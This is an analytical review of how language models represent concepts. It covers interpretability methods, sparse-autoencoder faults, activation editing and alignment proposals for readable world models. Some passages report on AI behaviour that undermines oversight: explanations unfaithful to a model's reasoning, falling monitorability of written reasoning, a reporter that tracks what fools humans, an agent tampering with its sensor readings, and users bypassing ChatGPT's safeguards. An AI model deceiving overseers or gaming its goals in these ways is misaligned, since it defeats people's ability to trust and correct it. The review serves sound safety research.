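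Facts that no person wrote can be traceable if a fixed rule produces them. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that fails three times to grasp a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds 12 times with 25 newtons. A program counts the logged attempts and records 25 newtons as the recommended force, with links to the evidence. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same entry. Qin and colleagues put off a version that uses a language model because its output could vary between runs, making it harder to audit. Their method works for quantities that a robot can log, but counting events cannot establish whether a company wants "region" to mean the customer's or the store's.

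Chethan suggests importing entries for machine names from plants' existing control systems, where engineers have already named the equipment. This would give each entry a source inside the company, though Chethan hasn't built the import. Talukder and colleagues recommend human review of definitions written by a language model, and comparison with ontologies made by experts. The reviewer would need the contract as well as the ontology, because the ontology alone wouldn't show that the model had left out a clause.

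Chethan's own argument about regulation also applies here. If a certification requirement has to be declared, a language model can draft the entry for the bonding station, but someone with the authority to declare the requirement still has to approve the entry.

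## Looking for concepts inside a language model

Chethan's lookup rejected BOND-1, but the language model had still turned "the bonding station" into an identifier internally. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, try to make such steps visible. They can read every number a model computes, but nobody has written down which numbers stand for which concepts. Some researchers look inside the model for concepts from an existing catalogue, such as WordNet. Others try to extract a catalogue from the model's activity.

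### WordNet's hierarchy in a model's output vectors

WordNet places mouse under mammal and mammal under animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked whether a language model's vectors have a matching arrangement.

They studied the last step of the calculation. By then the model has turned the text so far into a single vector, $\lambda$. It also has a fixed output vector, $\gamma$, for each word in its vocabulary. The model multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives each word a score called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities:

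$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}$$

Park and colleagues define a concept's vector by what happens when someone adds it to $\lambda$. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely. It should not change the balance between mammals and birds, or the balance between English and French. If such vectors exist, every animal word has the same product with the animal vector, and every other word has a product of zero. It also follows that

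$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a second vector at right angles to it. In an invented three-dimensional example, animal could be (1, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0) and bird (1, 0, 1).

| Word | Output vector | Product with animal | Product with mammal | Product with bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
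| robin | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| chair | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to $\lambda$ raises the logits of "dog" and "robin" by 1 each and leaves the logit of "chair" unchanged. This resembles inheritance, since a change made at "animal" affects every animal word equally.

Park and colleagues looked for this arrangement in two families of models, Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 WordNet concepts. They first rescaled the output vectors so that the vocabulary had the same spread in every direction, a step called whitening that doesn't change the model's predictions. They then estimated each concept's vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the other 30 percent. On a scale where 1 means a word has the concept and 0 means it doesn't, the held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the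 held-out words also scored near 0.

They also calculated what adding a direction does to the logits.

| Direction added | Average change along it | Contrast lower in the hierarchy | Average change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 | crystal to food | 0.38 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 | athlete to player | −0.15 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of a typical animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The lower contrasts barely change on average, but unlike inheritance in a written ontology, the effect varies from one pair of words to another. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation was 1.2, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

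A more important limit for ambiguous instructions is that each word has one output vector, however it is used. "Mouse" has the same vector whether the text is about a pet or a computer, so this geometry can't show which meaning the model used in a given sentence. Whitening, as Park and colleagues use it, also works only at the final layer, after most of the interpretation is done.

### Right angles in invented categories

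In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to perpendicular, unlike two random lines on paper. The vectors of Gemma-2B, the model in most of these tests, have 2,048 coordinates. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors with that many coordinates is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

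In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this fact and the whitening step together account for the right angles. They ran the published code on a set of emotion words and found joy roughly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They then made up five categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same pattern. It appeared even with random output vectors from an untrained model.

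A tiny vocabulary shows why. Suppose a language has six words, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular and of length one. Put a, b and c in an invented category, and make a the only member of an invented subcategory. If each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, the category is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and the subcategory is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of the category with the difference between the two is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, so they are at right angles, as Park and colleagues predicted for animals and mammals. The relation fails if the members' vectors are added instead of averaged, as Golechha and colleagues do. Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening makes their vectors only roughly perpendicular.

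Park and colleagues had checked for part of this. When they replaced a concept's true parent with a random concept, the right angle disappeared. They also estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70 percent of its words, so the words for "mammal" were no longer a strict subset of those for "animal". The right angles remained in the real vectors, but in the shuffled ones the cosine moved to about −0.2, roughly ten times what would be expected by chance.

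So the right angles are not entirely automatic, but the result for joy and sadness makes them poor evidence that a model has any particular concept. The test on held-out words is better evidence, because a vector estimated from some mammal words also picked out other mammal words. Sibling concepts such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors, and the similarity vanished when the researchers shuffled the words.

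Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchy is there and offer a simple explanation of where it comes from. For two words that occur with probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$, and near each other with probability $P_{ij}$, they calculate

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

which is zero if the words appear together only as often as chance would predict. Words that are close in WordNet tend to have higher values. For a taxonomy of organisms, the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$ fits the averages, where $d$ is the number of links between two words. Each extra link cuts the value by about 70 percent.

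This is enough to produce a hierarchy with the broadest division first. For just the four words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", the curve gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 for two animals or two plants, and 0.014 for an animal with a plant. A standard analysis then ranks the ways of dividing the words by how much of the pattern each explains. Animals against plants scores 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.11. Bird against fish scores 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, so it comes later.

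Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word vectors built from such counts and, approximately, in Gemma-2B. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also reproduced the near-right angles between animal and mammal. A model therefore doesn't need a special mechanism for "is a kind of" to end up with this geometry. Statistics about which words occur together yield broad categories of the kind that Cyc's staff typed in by hand. Lenat held that such statistics could not settle what "pen" means. Nava and Wyart didn't test his claim about ambiguous words, since they kept only words with a single place in their hierarchy. They leave the use of context to represent ambiguous words for later work.

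### Passing a property to the members of a category

In the household ontology, the hierarchy passed properties down. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested whether language models do this too. A typical question was "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The invented word keeps a model from answering from what it has read about dogs.

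The researchers paired categories with true members in 2,016 cases and with non-members in another 2,016. They chose half of the non-members for their resemblance to the category and half for their lack of it. One of the two measures of resemblance came from an experiment in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. On that measure, a penguin scores 0.82 for similarity to birds and a bee scores 0.92. A model that relied on resemblance would extend a property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins, while one that followed the hierarchy would do the opposite.

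Four models with two to nine billion parameters followed the hierarchy in 79 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among both members and non-members of a category, the models were more likely to say yes to those that resembled it. Llama 3 8B leaned toward yes, on average, for non-members that people found similar to the category.

People behave similarly. Rodriguez and colleagues cite experiments from 1998 in which participants extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. Nyga and Beetz deliberately built this kind of grading into their household robot. Researchers can inspect the robot's weights directly but have to infer the corresponding weights in a language model.

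To find where the models made this judgment, Rodriguez and colleagues exchanged parts of the calculation between questions:

1. They ran one question about a true member, such as birds and robins, and another about an outsider, such as birds and orchids.
2. A training procedure searched one layer's activity for the set of directions that best carried the judgment "B is a kind of A".
3. They copied the values along those directions from one run into the other and left everything else alone.
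4. They checked whether the answer changed as it should if the model now took an orchid for a bird.

The exchange worked best at the end of the second noun, around layers 10 to 20 in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. There it produced the expected answer in 85 percent of ordinary cases. The rate fell to 67 percent when the test contained only pairs in which a member doesn't resemble its category or a non-member does. When resemblance was measured using word senses, the rate fell only from 90 to 85 percent.

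Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled in the models they studied. In the household ontology, the link from MOUSE-ANIMAL to ANIMAL is explicit and anyone can inspect it. The closest equivalent to this link that they found in a model also responds to how similar two things are. Their models date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may separate category membership from similarity more cleanly.

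### Extracting a list with a sparse autoencoder

In all of these experiments, a person first chose a concept and then looked for it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network that derives a list of candidate concepts from the activity of the first. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model and record the vector $x$ at one layer for each word.
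2. An encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, which are zero or positive. Each position in the list is a *feature*, and a feature fires when its number is above zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original vector. It has one fixed direction $d_i$ for each feature and adds the directions up in proportion to how strongly the features fire: $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant vector.
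4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i$$

5. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and gives the feature a name.

The first term in step 4 penalizes a bad copy, and the second penalizes activity. The easiest way to satisfy both is to describe each vector with a few features out of many, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find. If it succeeds on a sentence about a mouse and a keyboard, an auditor might see a feature for computer equipment activate while a feature for rodents stays at zero, which would come close to showing directly which meaning the model used.

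In 2024, Anthropic trained autoencoders of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The features responded to recognizable subjects, and adjusting them could change what the model wrote. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version called Golden Gate Claude, in which it had amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge so much that the model kept mentioning the bridge.

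A feature's name can be misleading about what the feature covers. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes the results but points out that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes the strongest examples, but the weaker ones are far more numerous. A feature's name is therefore a guess based on a small and untypical sample, whereas a WordNet definition states what an entry covers, and readers can hold its author to it.

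### Missing and absorbed features

Anthropic's researchers also checked whether the list was complete. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet named every London borough, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs in the largest autoencoder, which had 34 million features.

The model evidently represented the other boroughs somehow, or it couldn't have named them. Removing MOUSE-DEVICE from the hand-built catalogue would stop the household program from choosing the device, but the model answers as before even if the autoencoder has no feature for a borough. Similarly, a program choosing from WordNet can return only the four meanings of "mouse" listed there, while no list of features limits a language model in this way. An auditor who sees no feature for a meaning may, however, conclude that the model lacks it, even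 though the model handles it perfectly well.

The check also depended on a list from outside the model. The researchers could count missing boroughs because a complete list of London's boroughs already exists. Lamazzi and colleagues needed their experts' list of tools for the same reason. Kilgarriff doubted that there could be a complete list of the word senses English speakers use. If he is right, an auditor can test only for the senses that somebody has thought of.

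A feature can also be on the list and fail to fire when it should. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces this fault, called feature absorption, to cases where one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, gives the example that every pig is a mammal. Ideally, a mammal feature would fire for every mammal and a pig feature would also fire for pigs, but training rewards a different arrangement.

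Suppose the directions for "mammal" and "pig" are perpendicular and of length one. In the desirable arrangement, both features fire at strength 1 on the word "pig", for a total activity of 2. If the pig feature also absorbs the mammal direction, its own direction points halfway between the two, and it can rebuild the same vector alone at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The copy is just as good and the penalty for activity is lower. Since every pig is a mammal, the combined feature never causes an error. The mammal feature still fires for dogs and cows, but no longer for pigs.

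*A is for Absorption* demonstrates this with artificial data. When a specific feature appeared only together with a general one, the autoencoder learned a general feature that stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The paper also proves that, in this setting, absorption always lowers the quantity that training minimizes. A longer list of features might include more London boroughs, but lengthening the list doesn't by itself stop absorption from lowering that quantity.

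In real language models, researchers measure absorption with first letters, where the right answer is obvious. SAEBench describes how a feature for words beginning with S might fire on 95 percent of such words and fail on the other 5 percent for no visible reason. It fails because more specific features have taken over. Sometimes a specific feature takes over only partly, or several take over together. The earlier test missed both cases, so SAEBench added measures for them.

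Absorption is the more misleading of the two faults for someone auditing an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a feature for pet mice has absorbed the direction for "animal", and the instruction is "The cage is open. Put the mouse away". The auditor checks the animal feature to see which kind of mouse the model has represented. The feature stays at zero, so the auditor concludes that the model took the mouse for a device, although the model has correctly represented the animal through the pet-mouse feature. Inheritance in the household ontology can't fail this way, because its only exceptions are those an author has written down.

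The vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily because they all contain the animal part, so separate features for them are hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues suggest borrowing from the structure of an ontology by listing "animal" once and then only what distinguishes mammals or birds from other animals. They propose this for later work and did not build it.

### Reading a representation and changing it

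Information that an auditor can read out of a model's activity may have no influence on what the model does. To test for influence, researchers change the activity and see whether the output changes.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, read and changed representations in the middle layers, which Park's method can't reach. They used hierarchies of places (such as Osaka in Japan in Eastern Asia), people, organizations, organisms and research topics. From the model's processing of phrases like "Osaka is part of", they derived a direction for each parent, for instance "part of Japan". To read a representation, they picked the parent whose direction matched it best. To change one, they subtracted the true parent's direction and added a different parent's, so that the model might continue "Paris is part of" with "Germany".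 They counted a change as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

The table gives success rates for two of the four models they tested.

| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B, read | Llama 3.1 8B, changed | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organizations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |
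| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |

Sakata and colleagues tested each model on branches of the hierarchy not used to derive the directions. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The reading therefore reflects how the models represent "part of" in general, rather than memorized pairs. However, they used only relations that the models already got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the rates don't apply to facts a model is unsure of.

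In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could read an organism's parent category from the model's activity 80 percent of the time, but editing that activity changed the model's answer only 12 percent of the time. The model may store the same fact in several places, or the direction they found may be a by-product that the answer doesn't depend on. In either case, an auditor who finds the right category in the activity can't assume that it produced the answer. The effects of individual edits were also hard to predict. After one edit, the model identified the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but after the same kind of edit, meant to change LeBron James's sport to tennis, it still identified him as a basketball player.

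The method also chooses only from a hierarchy that people supplied, returning the best match among the parent categories. For "dolphin", it correctly returned cetaceans but then placed cetaceans under fish. If a model had a category that was missing from the hierarchy, the method would report the nearest listed one.

None of these edits changed how a model understood an ambiguous word, but researchers could adapt the method. They would need pairs of texts that differ only in the clue, such as "The keyboard is in the drawer. Put the mouse away" and "The cage is open. Put the mouse away". They would copy the activity that seems to carry the meaning of "mouse" from the cage run into the keyboard run, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with category membership, and see whether the model now puts the mouse in the cage instead of the drawer. They would also have to check that the edit doesn't affect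 unrelated requests, because an edit that made the model talk about cages in every reply would have changed the topic rather than the reading of "mouse".

Researchers would have to search for the place to make such an edit, since a model may not settle the meaning at the word itself. A successful edit would show where the model represents the chosen meaning, but not why the model chose it. The household program's printout does give the reason for the program's choice.

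### A model's own explanation

Users have no access to any of this activity, but they can ask the model why it chose a reading or look at the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Such text helps an audit only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the choice.

A model's explanation can be true but unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. If someone asked a model in the experiment of Rodriguez and colleagues why robins are daxable, it would probably reply that robins are birds. This is correct, and an ontology would give the same reason. But the exchanges between questions indicate that resemblance also affects the model's answer, which the reply would omit. Nirenburg and colleagues conceded something similar about the tidy steps by which Claude arrived at an entry for "holder".

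Language model developers also read this written reasoning to detect misbehavior. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in its newest model, meaning that an observer could tell less from the reasoning about what the model was doing.

One test of faithfulness doesn't require access to the model's internals. Suppose a model takes "Put the mouse away before the children come in" to mean a pet mouse, but switches to a computer mouse when someone removes the words about the children. Those words influenced the choice, so an explanation that mentions only cages is incomplete. Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is complete, because the test covers only the influences that the tester thought to vary.

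## Proposals in AI alignment for a world model that people can read

People give instructions in terms of their own concepts, but a system that learned about the world from data may use different ones. To do what someone meant, the system has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to "mouse" or "away". Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, care about this step because they expect future systems to have more power and less supervision than a household robot. A capable system that misinterpreted an instruction could be effective at carrying out the wrong task.

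Several researchers have proposed a world model that people can read, which the system could use as its own model or people could use to interpret the system. Others hope that learned models will turn out to contain human concepts anyway.

### Finding a human concept in a learned model

Ontology identification is the problem of finding the part of a learned model that corresponds to a human concept. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explains it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery and uses a neural network, the predictor, to forecast what the cameras will show after each possible action. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there. The video can't settle this, because a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras. If the predictor has learned enough to foresee the trick, some part of its activity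 represents whether the diamond will be there, but nobody has labeled that part.

One approach is to train a second program, the reporter, to answer the owner's question from the predictor's activity, using cases in which people know the answer. Two different reporters would pass this training. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other reports whether a person watching the video would think so. They disagree only when the video fools people, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer, so an audit of the outcome can't tell them apart.

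People sometimes haven't settled what their own concepts cover. Researchers responding to the vault problem have discussed a robot surgeon that rebuilds a dog as its own mirror image. Every organ would look normal, but the dog would starve because its mirrored molecules couldn't process ordinary food. An owner who asked only for a healthy dog would be appalled, whereas a mirrored diamond would be as good as the original. The system has to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which changes matter, and examples of ordinary healthy dogs don't contain that information.

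### When the system replaces its model

A goal can also lose its meaning after someone has stated it successfully. As de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, explains, an agent might have a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. The model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it's no longer obvious which states satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. (He uses "ontology" for any model of the environment, including one that an agent has learned.)

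An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents care about the world, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with the readings instead of changing the world. In the vault, the corresponding goal would be to keep a diamond on the screen.

His own method translates the goal. For each state $t$ in the new model, a map $\phi$ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $s$ in the old one. If $U_0$ is the value of a state in the old model, its value in the new one is

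$$U_1(t) = \sum_s \phi(s \mid t)\,U_0(s)$$

A program looks for the maps between the old and new models that best preserve predictions. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensor readings. The program adjusts the maps to minimize the total mismatch.

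De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten attempts was:

| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
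| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would want. But if the original goal had been to stand in location 2, the same map would give the new location 2 a value of 1 and the middle location a value of 0.503. Only the person who set the goal can say whether standing in the middle should count as half a success.

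De Blanc presented the method as a starting point. He called it ad hoc and said that it applied only to a certain class of models and required too much computation for large ones. The method also needs both models in explicit form, which a neural network doesn't provide.

### Human labels for an unlabeled model

De Blanc's map uses only the structure of states and ignores their names. A person who wants to inspect a learned model needs names as well, and in 2021 Steven Byrnes suggested getting them from Cyc. He pictured an interpretability tool as an interface between readable concepts and patterns inside a neural network. English words would be poor labels for the concepts because many have several meanings, whereas Cyc has a separate label for each meaning it covers.

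Cyc's facts could also help check the match. For example, if researchers had linked a pattern in a network to Cyc's concept for bats (the animals), they could test whether the network was consistent with Cyc's facts about bats. Widespread disagreement would suggest that they had linked the wrong pattern. In a later funding proposal, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, Byrnes extended the idea to any open store of knowledge with clear labels. He also suggested an automated tool to match its entries with variables inside a language model, and expected that one entry might correspond to several variables, and one variable to several entries.

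The writer Gwern Branwen objected that researchers could already get such knowledge out of existing language models. He guessed that buying Cycorp would cost about $25 million, and thought most of what the money bought would be useless or quickly lose its value. Byrnes replied that he would welcome a store of knowledge that a program had generated, but he didn't see how it would get clear labels. He had assumed people would need to write hundreds of thousands of labels, such as one for "friend" in the Quaker sense.

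Language models have since made labels much easier to produce. *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models* (2024) derived general categories from ChatGPT's answers, including living organisms, inanimate objects and abilities. The paper warns that, strictly speaking, a language model doesn't use an ontology in either of the senses it distinguishes. But a model can write entries for an ontology, as Claude did for Nirenburg and colleagues' fuse procedure, and it can distinguish the Quaker sense of "friend" from the ordinary one if asked.

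Gwern was largely right about how labels could be produced, but a plausible label can fit its pattern poorly, as with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Cyc's facts might reveal such a mismatch. However, a network could be consistent with every fact about bats and use a pattern other than the labeled one to interpret "bat" in a particular sentence.

In January 2026, Byrnes marked his original post as badly outdated and referred readers to a revised section of his series on the safety of brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that learns and thinks the way the human brain does. He still wants the largest and best open world model that people can read, but he isn't particularly attached to Cyc and would prefer machine learning if it did the job better and more cheaply. He gives the project three stars out of five. He sees perhaps a 50 percent chance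 that future developers wouldn't use even an excellent model of this kind, or that it would help only slightly more than a mediocre one. He gives five stars to proving anything at all about what the entries in a learned world model mean.

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes also warns against relying on interpretability alone. He points out that some learned knowledge may be hard to describe, such as the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. People might be able to understand any one entry with effort, but there would be millions. A brain-like system would also keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to repeat the analysis, and a less careful competitor might not pause at all. Labels written in advance would help with the number of entries, but not with concepts that people have never had.

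### A common ground that engineers can reason about

In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden wants the readable model to cover the conversation itself. He starts from common ground, the shared understanding that Kwok and colleagues also want robots to represent. Suppose A says "He will come", and B replies "We will set off then". Both know that "he" is Fred because Fred is the only other person they can see, and that "then" is when Fred comes because A has just drawn attention to that time. "We" may or may not include Fred, and if the common ground doesn't settle this, B has to use a longer phrase.

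In Worden's design, a program that stores these shared facts sits between the user and a language model. It converts the words from both sides into symbols, compares them with what it has stored and intervenes when something doesn't fit. For "Put the mouse away", it would choose the most prominent mouse, perhaps a pet that the user mentioned a minute earlier. Worden has built a non-neural computational model of such conversations and offers it as proof that the approach is possible.

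He argues that the program must be symbolic. He says engineers trust a device when they have tested a theory of it that is simple enough to reason with. He imagines a multiplication program that looks up each answer in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, engineers know only that it works for those 120 cases, because nothing connects one entry in the table with another. He thinks large neural networks have the same problem. A theory of one would be a list of billions of connection weights, and nobody could use that list to prove anything general or to extrapolate from tests to real use.

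This conclusion is too strong. If testers choose the 120 multiplications at random from those that users will enter, they do learn something about the rest. A program that failed on 2.5 percent of inputs would pass all the tests with a probability of only

$$(1-0.025)^{120} \approx 0.048$$

The testers can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 2.5 percent, without any theory of the table. KnowNo uses similar reasoning to guarantee a success rate for household robots while treating the language model as a black box. Worden comes close to this point in a footnote, where he says that no finite number of tests may make it probable that the multiplier is correct. That is a good reason to doubt that the multiplier is always right, but tests can still support the claim that it is usually right.

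Random tests do stop being informative when the inputs change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a driver having to intervene. This is evidence of a low failure rate in the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Attackers are a harder case because they search for inputs that make the system fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Worden's conclusion is much more convincing for attacks and unfamiliar conditions than for ordinary requests.

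His premise that no tractable theory is possible is also doubtful. A complete list of weights is impossible to reason with, but a shorter description may exist, just as engineers can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without listing every molecule. Worden similarly points out that steam locomotives are complicated but have the simple, useful property of staying on their rails. Nava and Wyart's explanation of hierarchies in word vectors is a small theory of this kind for language models. It predicts something without listing weights, but it falls far short of a safety guarantee.

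Symbolic software doesn't automatically have a tractable theory either. Worden's untrustworthy multiplier is ordinary software with explicit entries. A proof that the common-ground program never loses a fact wouldn't show that it had extracted the right fact from the user's sentence. Worden admits that converting words into symbols with conventional software is a challenging research problem. He would start with a narrow range of conversations, extend it gradually and block whatever the program doesn't understand. Blocking would catch unknown words but, as with McShane and Nirenburg's agents, wouldn't always catch a familiar word used in a sense the program lacks.

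### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues also want an explicit world model, but they would accept a learned one. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain a black box.

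They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | Only the system's behavior |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its predictions |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people wrote |
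| 3 | Cause-and-effect models, possibly machine-generated | Everything, through a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal link to physics | A proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof |

Hand-written models already work in some controlled settings, such as aircraft control, but Dalrymple and colleagues think people probably can't write accurate enough models of users, economies or ecosystems. They suggest language models could write the world model as computer programs, which people would then audit. The model's rank would depend partly on how thoroughly people audited it. Making it accurate would be a major challenge.

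Human behavior is especially hard to model both readably and accurately. The proposed solution is to list a set of things a person might do and require the verifier to check every one, without estimating which is most likely. The same technique could apply to ambiguous instructions, though the paper doesn't discuss this. A verifier could approve a plan for "Put the mouse away" only if the plan was acceptable for both a live mouse and a computer mouse, so shutting the mouse in an airtight drawer would fail. But this method covers only the readings that somebody has included in the set.

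Ambiguity can also enter through the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications on a separate scale from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a specification written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box system. At level 4, the specification is in formal logic, but neural networks connect some of its terms to physical states. An auditor could read a rule against harming a pet, but whether the object on the table counted as a pet would still depend on a neural network.

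The main objection is that a proof about a world model is only as good as the model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because its supporters still have to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer to spend the time working out specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter's defense of the approach, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

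Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules. One reader replied, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are known and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. This reply is incomplete because, as the position paper shows, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. The meaning of "away" in a particular household is even further removed from physics.

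Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in two ways. A world model can include an estimate of its own unreliability, which then weakens the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per step, this gives 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can dispute an assumption they can read. However, their definition requires the world model to include every possible effect that matters to the specification, and reading the model may not reveal an effect that the people who built it overlooked.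 Overlooked effects will also make an estimate of $\epsilon$ too low.

A readable model may make people too confident. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of threats to robots and similar systems, warns that people tend to trust plausible visualizations too much, including those from a model that an attacker has tampered with. It lists auditing implicit world models as an open problem.

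### Learning a model that comes out readable

In *Research Agenda* (2025), independent alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a learning process that would produce a world model in symbolic form, separate from any system that acts. The aim is to avoid both writing a world model by hand and deciphering one. Understanding the model would be like studying a vast, complex program while learning new physics from a textbook, which is difficult but which people know how to approach.

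The mechanism is compression. Suppose a body of text implies that each of 50 animals eats, breathes and moves. A plain list needs 150 statements, while a hierarchy needs only 53, made up of three statements about animals in general and 50 links from each animal to that category. A program that searched for the shortest complete description of its data would therefore favor the hierarchy, and so could discover inheritance without being programmed to look for it. The description must also be lossless, so it would keep rare facts, such as the boxer's meaning of "mouse".

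To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people understand, such as Python. Writing the world model in a new, stranger language might be more efficient, but the process would first have to define that language in Python. A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its weights would add to the length. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, each simple given the ones before, which a person could follow from the beginning.

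One objection is that any advanced world model must be a mess. Ruthenis replies that people's own world models are a counterexample, since people can break down something as complicated as an economy into parts and understand each part. But people also recognize faces and judge moods without being able to explain how. Ruthenis acknowledges that people may have only intuitive access to parts of their own models, and argues that an external model as understandable as a person's own would be good enough.

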